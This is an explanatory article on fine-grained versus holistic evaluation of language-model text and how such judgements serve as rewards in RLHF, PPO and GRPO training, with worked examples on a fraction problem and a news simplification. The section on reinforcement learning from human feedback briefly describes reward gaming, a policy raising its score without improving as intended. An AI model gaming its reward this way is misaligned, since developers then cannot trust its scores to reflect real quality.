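# Fine-grained and task-specific evaluation of text written by language models, and its use for credit assignment in training

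## How a judgement of a text becomes a training signal

Fine-grained evaluation judges a text one part or one quality at a time. Holistic evaluation gives the whole text a single score or ranks one whole text above another. Developers of language models use both to measure how well a model writes and to train it to write better. In training, the choice between them affects credit assignment, the problem of deciding how much each part of a text contributed to its reward.

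In *Evaluation of LLM-generated Text*, the first part of a tutorial at the 2024 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Yao Dou discussed fine-grained evaluation alongside task-specific evaluation, which uses scores designed for one kind of task, such as simplifying sentences. Dou claimed several benefits for fine-grained evaluation. These claims are partly about how a judgement affects a model, so they depend on some idea of how a model writes and how training changes it.

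A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A user supplies a prompt, meaning a question or an instruction. The software draws a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. The resulting text is the output, or response. The software never erases a token, so a wrong number early in an answer stays there, and the model computes the probabilities of all later tokens from a text that contains it.

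### What people use a score for

In *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations*, Lan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) call human judgement the gold standard, but add that it is expensive and can't be reproduced exactly. Researchers have therefore developed many automatic methods, which they check by measuring how closely the results agree with human judgements. A method may score a single output, choose between two, or give one score to all of a model's outputs on a test set. Since 2023, according to Dou, evaluators have also prompted a second language model, called an LLM judge, to do the judging.

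A judgement needs the least detail when it is used to compare models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed people outputs from OpenAI's GPT-3 and from InstructGPT, a further-trained version of GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, people preferred InstructGPT's output about 85% of the time. They even preferred the output of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to that of the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion. A simple preference is enough for a result like this, because the quirks of single judgements average out over many prompts and nobody needs to know which sentence decided each preference.

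A second use of a judgement is to filter training data. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had a model write solutions to mathematics problems, kept those that reached the correct final answer, and trained the model on them so that it would write one step per line. This kind of filter also keeps solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning, but that did little harm here because the aim was only to teach a format.

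A score can also be used to choose among candidate answers. In best-of-N, the model writes many answers to one question, perhaps a hundred, and the user sees the one an evaluator scores highest. This changes which answer the user gets without changing the model. Lightman and colleagues tested their evaluators only in this way, and deliberately did not use them to train the model that wrote the solutions. Their paper is probably the best-known evidence for judging step by step, but an evaluator that picks well from a fixed set of answers may or may not be good to train on, because training changes the answers it has to judge.

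### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Training on a score usually means reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and an algorithm makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. The language model is the policy, a rule for choosing the next token given the text so far. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), each token is an action, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and an episode ends when the output does.

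In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from human judgements. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors for RLHF and carried it out in three stages.

1. The contractors wrote good answers by hand, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This took about 13,000 prompts.
2. For some 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked several outputs to the same prompt. From the rankings the researchers trained a reward model, a model that reads a prompt and an output and returns one number.
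3. For 31,000 prompts the policy wrote outputs, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the policy towards higher scores. The contractors labelled nothing at this stage.

The reward model is trained on pairs of outputs because there are no correct scores to train it on. For each pair, training raises the score of the output that people preferred relative to the score of the other, so only differences between scores are meaningful and the scale has no natural zero. The purpose is to have a model that, after training on some tens of thousands of rankings, can score any number of outputs that no person has read. Developers can also repeat the process by collecting new comparisons on the improved policy and training a new reward model on them.

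When a contractor ranks an answer last, the ranking doesn't record the reason, which might be an invented date or a paragraph that nobody asked for. Wu and colleagues' main complaint about holistic feedback on long outputs is that it doesn't show which part was at fault or what kind of fault it was. The reward model has to infer this from regularities across thousands of pairs, and it may learn the wrong ones. A policy can then raise its score without improving in the way the score was meant to measure, which is called reward gaming. A common way to limit this is to penalize the policy at each token for drifting away from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues include this penalty to keep the text fluent.

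The method worked despite this. On tasks where the answer should contain only what the input contains, such as summaries, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It still sometimes invented facts and gave long, hedging answers to simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues note that it had learned mostly the preferences of their own contractors and researchers.

### Two outputs with mistakes in them

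Dou's slides illustrate finer judgement with two outputs. One is a solution to a school problem, which asks for the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. With x as the numerator, the solution sets x/(3x − 7) equal to 2/5, turns that into 5x = 2(3x − 7), and expands it to 5x = 6x − 14. These steps are correct, but the solution then gives x = 7. The answer should be x = 14, which makes the fraction 14/35, or 2/5.

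Five lines of the solution are correct and one is wrong. The example comes from Lightman and colleagues, who used it to show the screen on which their labellers marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral. An outcome reward depends only on the finished output or its final answer, so this solution would count as a failure. A process reward is given for each intermediate step, so the five correct lines could score well and the wrong one badly.

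The other output simplifies a news sentence. The original reports that grocery inflation in the United Kingdom has reached a record high of 17.1%, amid general inflation, supply chain trouble and high energy costs. In GPT-4's version, the cost of groceries rises "to a record 17.1%", and a second sentence says this is "due to" the same conditions.

*Dancing Between Success and Failure* (Heineman, Dou and colleagues, 2023), the source of the example, marks two faults in it. "The cost of groceries" is a bad substitute for "grocery inflation", because 17.1% is the rate at which prices rose, and a price cannot rise to a percentage. Replacing "amid" with "due to" changes the information, because "amid" gave only the circumstances and "due to" states a cause. The paper also marks successes, such as the split of one long sentence into two.

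I think the first fault is clear, but the second is arguable, because journalists often use "amid" to hint at a cause. ChatGPT makes the same swap in another of the paper's examples, about a closed border crossing in Poland. Heineman and colleagues present that sentence as an example of helpful reordering and don't mention the changed word. A program can check a mathematical answer such as x = 7, but a fine-grained judgement of prose depends on how someone reads it, and readers may differ.

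### Advantage, PPO and GRPO

A raw reward is a poor guide to what training should strengthen, because half marks may be an excellent result on a very hard problem and a bad one on an easy problem. Algorithms therefore use the advantage, which is how much better a token or an output did than expected. The update makes a token more likely in that context if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward.

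Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a value model alongside the policy. The value model estimates from the text so far how much reward is still to come. In ordinary RLHF, as Wu and colleagues describe it, the reward model's single score goes to the last token of the output and every earlier token gets zero. PPO uses the value model's estimates to spread credit for that score over the earlier tokens. If the estimate drops after a certain token, that token tends to get a negative advantage. "Proximal" refers to a limit on the update. PPO clips the incentive to move a token's probability far from what it was when the policy generated the output.

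For the fraction problem, a good value model would predict a high chance of success up to 5x = 6x − 14 and a low one at the 7. PPO would then assign most of the blame to the 7, although the reward only reflected a wrong final answer. PPO can in principle find a mistake from a holistic reward alone, but how well it does so depends on how accurately the value model predicts that a partial solution will fail.

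Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper, doesn't use a value model. Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this saves memory, because there is one fewer set of model weights to hold. The policy writes a group of outputs to the same prompt, and the group's average reward serves as the expected reward. Each output's advantage is its reward minus that average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that with an outcome reward, every token of an output gets the same advantage.

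Suppose the policy answers the fraction problem four times, and a program gives 1 for the answer 14 and 0 for anything else. If one output is right and three are wrong, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each token has an advantage of about +1.7 in the right output and about −0.6 in the wrong ones. In the output that ends with x = 7, the correct line 5x = 6x − 14 gets the same −0.6 as the mistake after it. If all four outputs were right, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the problem. *VeriGate* (2026) mentions both this limit and the uniform advantage across each output's tokens.

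The advantages in a group add up to zero, which limits the harm to correct lines in failed outputs. If all four outputs open with the same correct lines, the one increase and three decreases in the probability of those lines roughly cancel, and the remaining update applies where the outputs differ. This cancelling works properly only if each token counts equally, and in the original GRPO a token in a long output counted for less than one in a short output. *PrAg-PO* (2026) describes a version, now common in training software, that weighs all tokens in the group equally, and calls the result fairer credit assignment, though it is fairer only between outputs. Real outputs also seldom share their wording, so the correct lines of a failed solution are still penalized somewhat.

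GRPO also has a variant for process rewards. Each step gets its own reward, the algorithm normalises these across the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards from that point to the end. The line 5x = 6x − 14 is therefore still penalised for the mistake x = 7, which comes after it, while any step after the mistake is not. So even when the step rewards locate an error correctly, the algorithm also penalises the steps that led up to it.

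### Three claims to test

Dou first claims that fine-grained evaluation brings out nuances between outputs. If a second simplification of the grocery sentence kept "amid" but left the sentence long, a holistic score might well rate the two simplifications equally. Measurement is needed to determine whether judging each edit separately would tell them apart reliably, and do so better than a good holistic score.

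Another claim is that fine-grained feedback is more precise and interpretable. A label such as "bad substitution" on four words is more specific than a score of 70 out of 100, but it helps somebody repair the text or the model only if it is correct and other judges would put it on the same words.

The last claim is that both controllability and credit assignment improve. Better controllability would mean that a developer can get more faithfulness and a little less simplicity by, say, changing the weights of separate judgements. The test for credit assignment is harder. Training on the rejection of the sixth line of the fraction solution has to produce a better policy than training only on the fact that the answer, 7, is wrong. It also has to do better than training with a value model or a large enough group of samples, both of which already recover part of the same information from a single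 score.

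## What "task-specific" and "fine-grained" mean

Dou's three claims compare fine-grained evaluation with evaluation labeled "task-specific" in the slides. The slides' main example of a task-specific score is LENS, a model that rates text simplifications. One of their examples of fine-grained evaluation is SALSA, the scheme behind the marks on the grocery sentence. But SALSA also rates text simplifications, so it is as task-specific as LENS. Dou, who helped develop both, probably meant to contrast giving an output one score with giving it many, and "task-specific" is a confusing name for single-score evaluation.

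### What BLEU and SARI count

Text simplification means making a text easier to read while keeping its meaning. A writer can replace hard words, drop minor details or split long sentences, so one sentence has many good simplifications. The older automatic scores compare a system's output with a reference simplification written by a person.

BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many of the output's n-grams (runs of n neighbouring words) also occur in the reference. Dou's slides use the output "In 1998, Culver ran for Iowa Secretary of State and won" and the reference "Culver ran and won Iowa's secretary of State in 1998". If we ignore capitals and count "Iowa's" as "Iowa" plus an ending, 10 of the output's 11 words occur in the reference, as do 5 of its 10 pairs and 1 of its 9 triples. BLEU takes the geometric mean of such fractions and multiplies it by a penalty for short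 outputs, because otherwise an output of two or three words likely to be in the reference could get a perfect score.

In Dou's example, the output is identical to the input, so the system simplified nothing. This doesn't affect the BLEU score, because the formula doesn't use the input. *Translate or Simplify First* (2026) reports that earlier studies found that BLEU penalises legitimate simplification and may fall as simplicity rises.

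SARI, a metric designed for simplification, compares the output with both the input and the references, and gives separate credit for the words the system added, deleted and kept. Copying the sentence about Culver deletes nothing, while the reference drops "for", so the copy should lose points.

Papers differ on how SARI is calculated. *LLM-Guided Planning and Summary-Based Scientific Text Simplification* (2025) describes it as the average of three F1 scores, one for each operation. An F1 score balances precision, here the share of the system's edits that the references support, against recall, the share of the references' edits that the system made. *LENS* (Maddela, Dou and colleagues, 2022) describes SARI as a mixture of F1 and precision. In *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025), the organisers of a shared task on medical abstracts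 report that two implementations of SARI gave significantly different scores for some passages. They used the original because they knew of no evidence that the other agrees with human judgement.

SARI is still the usual choice. *Simplify-This* (2026) calls it the de facto standard. *SimpCue* (2026) uses it as the primary metric but cautions that a valid simplification may differ from a single reference.

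That caution points to the main weakness of counting words, which is that the score may not reflect how serious an error is. In the grocery sentence, GPT-4 wrote "expensive energy" for "high energy costs". If the reference kept the original phrase, SARI and BLEU would both penalize this harmless paraphrase. The serious mistake, a price that rises "to" 17.1%, might lower the score very little, since a correct sentence would contain most of the same words.

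BERTScore, a later method, compares vectors that a language model computes for the words in their context, so synonyms count as close. Maddela and colleagues used BERTScore and SARI to score human simplifications and the outputs of four deliberately bad systems. One system copied the input, one dropped 10% of its words, one scrambled 5% of them, and one put a full stop in the middle. BERTScore ranked some of the bad systems above the human simplifications. SARI gave the copying system a low score but scored the three that damaged the sentence higher, because it rewards edits, even harmful ones.

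### How LENS learned from human ratings

Maddela and colleagues instead trained a model to predict human ratings, which they collected with their own procedure, Rank & Rate. An annotator sees many simplifications of one sentence together, sometimes more than 20. Software groups them by whether they mainly split, delete or paraphrase, and highlights the edits in each. The annotator corrects the grouping and highlighting, then ranks the outputs and scores each from 0 to 100 for overall quality. Good systems differ little, and according to Dou's slides, small differences are easier to judge side by side.

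The annotators therefore look at single edits before they decide, but LENS learns only from the one number that they settle on.

For training, the researchers used simplifications of 100 sentences by 24 systems, four of them human writers. They collected five ratings of each of the 2,400 simplifications, or 12,000 in total. For testing, they chose 60 longer sentences that had just appeared on Wikipedia. Four models, including two set-ups of GPT-3.5, and two people simplified these sentences. The researchers collected three ratings of each of the 360 simplifications, or 1,080 in total.

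Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.70 on the training set but only 0.32 on the test set, where the outputs were closer in quality. When annotators rated fluency, meaning and simplicity separately on the same test outputs, agreement was even lower, at 0.23 on a five-point scale and 0.25 on a 100-point scale. This is slight evidence that finer questions don't always produce more reliable answers, but the comparison isn't clean because Rank & Rate also put the outputs side by side and highlighted the edits.

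LENS predicts a rating from the input, the output and a reference. When there are several references, it computes a rating with each and keeps the highest. Training gives more weight to the references that best match the output, so an output that splits a sentence is not penalised for differing from a reference that only paraphrases it.

To test LENS, the researchers took pairs of simplifications of the same sentence and checked whether it ranked them in the same order as the annotators. They left out pairs whose ratings were within five points of each other or whose order the annotators disputed, so the test covered only the easier pairs. They measured agreement with a form of Kendall's tau, which subtracts the number of pairs in the wrong order from the number in the right order and divides by the total. LENS scored 0.331, SARI 0.149, BERTScore 0.112 and BLEU −0.033. This means LENS ordered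 about 67% of the pairs correctly, SARI 57%, BERTScore 56% and BLEU 48%, while random guessing would get 50%.

Maddela and colleagues found that LENS, which agrees better with people than SARI does, was much better for selecting a model's outputs but had no advantage as a training signal, at least on the 60 sentences they tested. They had a small model write many candidates for each sentence and used a metric to select one. People gave the candidates selected with LENS an average of 72.8 out of 100, compared with 68.7 for the model's ordinary outputs and 64.3 for the candidates selected with SARI. When the researchers trained the model with each metric as the reward, the average was 70.9 with SARI and 68.9 with LENS. In a sentence-by-sentence comparison of the two trained models, each was better in 28% of cases and the rest were ties.

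### Scores that cover many tasks

A general evaluator can score responses to requests that LENS can't handle, such as writing a poem or debugging a program. The most common kind is a preference reward model like the one used to train InstructGPT, which takes the task from the prompt and needs no reference. *AutoMetrics* (2025) includes both task-specific and general evaluators in its collection, with BLEU, SARI and LENS alongside several general reward models.

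A score can be more or less task-specific. Maddela and colleagues trained LENS on sentences from Wikipedia, but its scores also matched human judgments of simplified news better than SARI or BERTScore did. Other researchers have used SARI for related tasks such as splitting sentences and rewriting scientific text. Dou asks in the slides whether even general reward models work well on tasks missing from their training data, but leaves the question open.

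### Two questions, four combinations

Dou divides learned evaluators into task-specific, general and fine-grained ones. "Task-specific" and "general" describe how many tasks an evaluator covers, while "fine-grained" describes how detailed its judgments are, so an evaluator can fit two groups. SALSA is in Dou's fine-grained group although it covers only simplification. HelpSteer2, a dataset from Nvidia for training reward models, is in the general group although people rated each output on five separate attributes.

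It is clearer to keep the two questions apart, which gives four combinations.

| | One judgement of the whole output | Separate judgements |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of task | LENS | SALSA |
| Many kinds of task | Preference reward model | LLM judge with a rubric |

GPT-4's version of the grocery sentence can illustrate all four. The scores are invented to show the form of each result.

LENS would need the original sentence, GPT-4's version and at least one human simplification, and might give a score of 70. Maddela and colleagues set up the scale so that 50 is an average rating, and 70 is about half a standard deviation above that. A score of 70 would therefore mean that the simplification is fairly good, but it would give no information about groceries or causes.

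A preference reward model would take the request to simplify and GPT-4's answer as input, and might output a score of 1.9. This score is meaningful only in comparison with another. Suppose the model gives 2.6 to a version that says food prices are rising at a record annual rate of 17.1%. Under the formula that developers usually use to train these models, the chance that people prefer the output with the higher score is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the difference between the scores. Here d is 0.7, so the chance is about 67%. People could prefer that version because of the corrected rate, or just because the sentence is shorter.

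SALSA would produce a list of edits, each with its location, its type and a rating from 1 (minor) to 3 (major). The list would include the two faults and the successful split, and an annotator would probably also give credit for changing "supply chain issues" to "supply chain problems".

An LLM judge would need a rubric, which is a set of criteria. One for this sentence might be:

- It presents 17.1% as the rate at which prices are rising. (No)
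- It names Kantar Worldpanel as the source of the figure. (Yes)
- It mentions inflation, supply chains and energy. (Yes)
- It claims no cause that the original doesn't claim. (No, on a strict reading)
- No sentence has more than 25 words. (Yes: the longest has 20, and the original has 34)

The output meets three of the five criteria. The list also explains the result to somebody who has never heard of SALSA.

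This rubric is useless for any other sentence, but its cell counts as general because the judge is general. The same language model can assess a poem or a medical answer if somebody writes a rubric for it. A developer who wants fine judgements on a million different prompts therefore needs either a million rubrics or one so broad that its criteria fit everything, such as "keeps to the facts".

### Five ways for a judgement to be fine

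A fine-grained judgement has to separate something, so a scale with more points isn't enough. LENS can give 70 or 71 where a simpler score would be "good", but it still gives one number for everything at once. A fine-grained judgement can separate or add at least five things.

The most obvious way for an evaluation to be fine-grained is by location. A judgement can apply to a few words, a sentence or a step of reasoning, such as the last line of the fraction solution.

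A judgement can also name a type of error. "Bad substitution" and "factual error" require different repairs even when they apply to the same words. Types can cover successes too, and much of SALSA's purpose is to count good edits as well as bad ones. Heineman and colleagues argue that a scheme that counts only errors favours bland outputs, which contain few errors because they attempt little.

A criterion is a requirement that the evaluator sets in advance. When Maddela and colleagues asked for separate ratings of each criterion, the language model T5-3B scored 94 out of 100 for fluency, the highest of all six systems and above both human writers, but 58 for simplicity, the lowest of the six. An overall rating would show only that T5-3B was weak, not that it wrote fluently but barely simplified anything.

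Severity ratings distinguish small faults from large ones. They are most useful when combined with the location or type of each fault, because a count that ignores severity may make ten trivial slips look worse than one false claim. A single severity rating for a whole output is effectively a holistic score.

The last addition is a written explanation. Prometheus 2, an open language model that specialises in evaluating other models, gives its reasons along with its verdict. An explanation can include any of the other four additions, and it can cover things that nobody anticipated when listing the types. But a training algorithm needs numbers, so somebody has to turn the words into numbers or use them in another way, for instance as instructions for a revision. Dou describes evaluators of this kind as more interpretable but perhaps less accurate.

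An evaluation can have some of the five without the others. SALSA has location, type and severity, while the rubric for the grocery sentence has only criteria. That rubric also shows which words are faulty, but only because its writer already knew what could go wrong. If the criterion were "keeps the original meaning", the verdict would still be "no", but the reader would have to search for the fault.

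### Holistic, analytic and atomic rubrics

The most detailed attempt to classify rubrics is in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how developers use them. It borrows three levels from educational testing.

A holistic rubric produces one overall judgement, such as 70 out of 100 for the grocery sentence. An analytic rubric divides quality into dimensions and scores the output on each, such as 3 out of 5 for meaning, 4 for simplicity and 5 for fluency. An atomic rubric consists of statements that are either true or false of the output, such as the five criteria above.

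Chen and colleagues treat the holistic kind as a forerunner rather than a proper rubric. To them, a proper rubric is an organised set of criteria, stated in words, that can each be checked independently. Independence matters when the results are added up. If the grocery rubric also had the criterion "contains no factual errors", the mistake about 17.1% would lower the score by two points instead of one.

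Atomic criteria suit requirements that a judge can check one by one, such as whether a sentence has more than 25 words. This is why Chen and colleagues associate them with factual accuracy and with following instructions. They work less well for qualities such as simplicity, because the judgment depends on the reader and a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how close the case was.

*DETECT* (2025), which describes a metric for German simplifications, shows why someone might replace a holistic rubric with an analytic one. The guide for LENS's ratings describes five levels of quality, with simplicity, meaning and fluency all improving from each level to the next. But making a sentence simpler often loses some of its meaning, since the easiest way to simplify is to leave things out. None of the five levels describes a very simple sentence that has lost half its content. DETECT therefore has an LLM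 judge rate the three qualities separately.

Chen and colleagues also separate output-level from process-level rubrics, much as others separate outcome rewards from process rewards. They say this distinction is independent of whether a rubric is holistic, analytic or atomic, which gives them their own grid of six cells. G-Eval, a method for scoring text with GPT-4, is analytic and output-level. HealthBench, a set of tests for medical answers, is atomic and output-level.

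This grid is more precise than Dou's list, but it leaves out error types, severity, and location within a finished text. SALSA, for example, marks phrases in the final output, and these phrases aren't intermediate steps.

### Hard cases

Some common scores are difficult to place, and the difficulty often lies in how people use the score.

HelpSteer2 rates each output for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, each on a five-point scale. These ratings are fine-grained by criterion but not by location, because each score applies to the whole output. If a long answer gets a low mark for correctness, the developer knows that something in it is false but has to search the whole answer to find it.

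Labels that mark each step of a solution correct or incorrect have the opposite profile. They are fine-grained by location, since a six-line solution gets six verdicts, but they don't identify the kind of error. In the fraction problem, they mark "x = 7" as wrong without showing whether the fault is in the arithmetic, the logic or the copying. Chen and colleagues put these labels in the cell for process-level and holistic rubrics, where "holistic" means that each step gets a single undivided verdict.

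Exact match compares the final answer with a stored one, so the fraction solution gets zero. Developers usually treat this result as a score for the whole output, which makes it holistic even though it checks only the final answer against one criterion. If they also score other criteria, such as the clarity of the explanation, it becomes one of several fine-grained judgements. Exact match can be used for any task with a single checkable answer, but each question needs its own stored answer.

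Separate judgements can also become holistic again when somebody combines them. DETECT does this with its ratings for meaning (M), simplicity (S) and fluency (F):

- If the lowest of the three is under 25, the score is that lowest rating.
- Otherwise the score is 0.4M + 0.4S + 0.2F.

Suppose the grocery sentence gets 60 for meaning, 80 for simplicity and 95 for fluency. Its score is 24 + 32 + 19, or 75. A cautious version that keeps the meaning perfectly but hardly simplifies might get 100, 40 and 95, which also comes to 75. The combined score doesn't show that the first output needs a correction and the second needs easier words. The rule for ratings under 25 at least stops fluency and simplicity from making up for a complete loss of meaning.

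Step labels can also be combined into a single score. Dou's slides describe computing a reward for a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. A solution with five steps at 0.95 and one at 0.1 gets about 0.08. This is a sensible way to rank solutions, but nobody could tell from the 0.08 alone which step was bad.

The same issue arises with unit tests, which are small programs that run a piece of code on a known input and check the result. Suppose a model writes a function to find the median of a list, and it passes seven of ten tests. The three failures all involve lists with an even number of entries. Reported separately, the ten results form an atomic rubric, which is useful here because a programmer would know straight away that the function doesn't average the two middle values. The rubric is not fine by location, since a failed test identifies an input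 and not a line of code. If the developer reports only that 70% of the tests passed, that is a holistic score.

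## Whether finer judgements tell similar outputs apart

Two outputs with different faults can get the same score. Both versions of the grocery sentence, for example, got 75 under DETECT's formula. Such a tie can hide a serious fault. For example, translation A of a medicine leaflet might be perfect except that it tells the patient to take two tablets a day instead of one, so it shouldn't be printed. Translation B might have the right dose but five clumsy phrases. A rater might well give each 70 out of 100.

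In cases like this, Dou's claim that fine-grained evaluation brings out nuances is true almost by definition if the judgements are correct, because a list of faults contains more information than their total. It is less obvious that finer judgements help to decide which of two similar outputs is better. Overall ratings are noisy. Suppose one output is 3 points better on a 100-point scale, and different people's ratings of the same output have a standard deviation of 10. With three ratings of each output, the better one gets the higher average only about 64% of the time. Finer judgements improve on this only if they vary less, or if looking for particular faults helps annotators notice things they would otherwise miss.

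### Marking errors in translations

The most thorough comparison comes from machine translation, where evaluators use a framework called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) asked professional translators to read each segment, usually a sentence, in the context of its document and highlight every error. The translators gave each error a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. A minor error adds 1 point to the segment's score, a major error adds 5, and a minor punctuation error adds 0.1. A segment too garbled to annotate scores 25. Lower scores are better.

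With these weights, leaflet A gets 5 points for one major error and leaflet B gets 5 points for five minor ones, so they still tie. Only the list of errors shows how they differ. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced stable rankings with clear differences between systems. The weight therefore doesn't measure how much worse a reader finds a major error than a minor one.

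They applied MQM to ten sets of English-to-German translations and ten sets of Chinese-to-English translations, some by machines and some by people, and compared the results with the ratings from WMT, the annual competition that the machine translations came from. For English to German, the WMT ratings placed one human translation fourth and another, a deliberately free paraphrase, last. MQM ranked all three human translations above the mach translations, with 0.75 to 1.41 error points per segment, compared with 2.02 for the best machine.

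In the same study, a separate group of professional translators gave each segment a single score from 0 to 6, and they also put all the human translations first. For English to German, their ranking differs from the MQM ranking only in the order of two neighbouring systems. For Chinese to English, the only difference is that the single scores leave two systems tied. Crowd workers using the same scale put the paraphrase fifth and one of the Chinese-to-English human translations seventh. Most of the improvement over the crowd's ranking therefore seems to come from hiring professionals rather than from finer judgement, and perhaps also from collecting three ratings per segment instead of one.

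Freitag and colleagues argue that MQM is still needed when two systems are close. Their example is two Chinese-to-English systems, from DiDi and Tencent, which differ by only 0.04 when professionals rate them on a 0-to-6 scale. They give the MQM difference as 0.19, though the scores in their results table differ by 0.29. But MQM scores also spread more widely, with the eight machine systems spanning 0.82 points on MQM and 0.14 on the 0-to-6 scale. The gap between DiDi and Tencent is about 29% of the systems' range on the 0-to-6 scale and, using the table's scores, 35% of their range on MQM, so most of the apparent gain comes from MQM's wider spread.

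The two methods disagree more about single segments, where their correlation (Kendall's tau) is only about 0.5. Professionals using a single scale and those using MQM would therefore rank many pairs of sentences in opposite orders. Freitag and colleagues treat MQM as the standard, so their comparison can't show which method is right about those pairs.

Agreement between annotators gives some reason to favour MQM. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites agreement between pairs of MQM annotators of about 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English, and calls this significantly better than for methods that collect a single score. But among the six English-to-German annotators, the strictest gave 23% more error points than average, the most lenient gave 15% fewer, and one of them hardly used the category for awkward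 style. Freitag and colleagues estimate that a ranking close to that of the full study needs about 950 segment ratings per system for English to German and about 3,700 for Chinese to English.

### Marking successes as well

SALSA adapts this kind of marking to simplification, where most changes to a sentence are intentional and many are good. The annotator compares the original with the simplified version and marks each edit as an insertion, deletion, substitution, reordering, sentence split or structural change. The annotator then decides whether the edit leaves the reader with less, the same, more or different information. These choices place the edit in one of 21 types, which include successes such as a helpful elaboration, errors such as a bad deletion, and a type for trivial changes. Finally, the annotator rates how much the edit helps or harms, from 1 to 3.

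Heineman and colleagues hired six students, trained them with over 100 examples, and collected 19,000 annotations on 840 simplifications. The annotations distinguish between systems that are weak for opposite reasons. Two versions of T5 changed very little, which fits T5-3B's low rating for simplicity. MUSS, a system built for simplification, made more varied edits than GPT-3.5 but also made a great many errors.

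How much annotators agree depends on the kind of edit. Their agreement on which words belonged to an edit, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 0 means chance), was 0.75 for deletions, 0.66 for sentence splits, 0.25 for changes of structure and 0.12 for moves of single words. For word moves, the three annotators never all marked the same token. A fourth annotator had to settle the differences before anyone could rate the edits.

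Annotators disagreed partly about what makes a good simplification. Bad deletions made up 35% of the errors in the human simplifications and 8% of those by GPT-3.5 with examples in its prompt. When one writer removed the word "director" before the name Samuel Fuller, some annotators called it a bad deletion and others thought it was fine. Both views are reasonable, because whether the word is needed depends on whether the reader already knows who Fuller is. The detailed annotations here reflect differences between annotators as much as differences between outputs.

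Heineman and colleagues also used the annotations to train LENS-SALSA, a version of LENS that predicts the quality of each word as well as of the sentence, and needs no reference. Its scores correlated at 0.45 with those computed from the SALSA annotations, compared with 0.33 for LENS. The comparison favours LENS-SALSA because it was trained on the same type of annotations as the test used. Its correlation was much higher for successes (0.46) than for errors (0.17), which a tool needs to catch to tell two good simplifications apart. Errors may be harder to predict because they are rare and varied in the output of good systems.

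### Counting facts

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) breaks a text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. "She was born in Leeds in 1950 and became a judge" contains three: the place, the year and the profession. Annotators check each fact against Wikipedia, and the score is the share that Wikipedia supports.

Some evaluators judge units smaller than a sentence because a sentence is often only partly true. In biographies by ChatGPT, the average sentence held 4.4 facts, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Evaluators who judge whole sentences can add a label for partial support, which people apply inconsistently, or they can fail every sentence that contains an error. Min and colleagues show two biographies that both score 0 under this strict rule but score 66.7% and 10.0% when facts are counted individually.

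In the tenth of the data that two people labelled, their labels matched for 88% to 96% of facts, depending on which model wrote the biographies. That is high, but Min and colleagues chose biographies because the facts in them are seldom debatable. The labelling cost about $4 per output. It also showed that facts late in a biography are wrong more often than facts near the beginning, which a score for the whole text would hide.

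FActScore can still give the same score to outputs that a reader would rate differently, because it weights every fact equally. If two biographies each have 20 facts and one error, both get 95%, even if one gets the person's profession wrong and the other only the middle name. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists this equal weighting among the method's basic assumptions. The score also ignores what a text leaves out. A biography with only five safe facts, all correct, gets 100%, while one with 38 correct facts out of 40 gets 95%, although most readers would learn far more from the second.

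### Specific errors and overall preferences

Wu and colleagues collected fine-grained and holistic feedback from the same group of workers, on answers to questions that came with Wikipedia passages. For fine-grained feedback, a worker marked the irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent parts of one answer, then the factual errors, then the missing information. For holistic feedback, a worker compared four answers to one question in all six possible pairs, and chose the better of each pair or declared a tie. Either task took about six minutes per question and paid about $1.65, although the fine-grained task covered only one answer.

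Two workers marked errors in the same 300 answers, but they seldom chose exactly the same words. Wu and colleagues therefore trained their reward models on whole sentences and parts of sentences instead of the exact words marked. The workers agreed more often on whether an error was present. They agreed about irrelevance, repetition or incoherence in 83% of the parts of sentences, about factual errors in 92% of sentences, and about missing information in 85% of answers. Wu and colleagues report lower agreement on overall preferences, and attribute the difference to the more concrete definitions of the specific errors.

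These percentages look better than they are because they include agreement by chance. Workers judged 75% of the answers incomplete. Two people who each gave that verdict at random 75% of the time would agree on 62.5% of answers, so 85% is only 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, which is still respectable.

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model on each kind of judgement. The model for completeness picked the right answer in 70.9% of pairs, and the model for overall preference did so in 57.2%. Guessing would give 50%. They take this to support their view that holistic judgements of long answers are more ambiguous and subjective.

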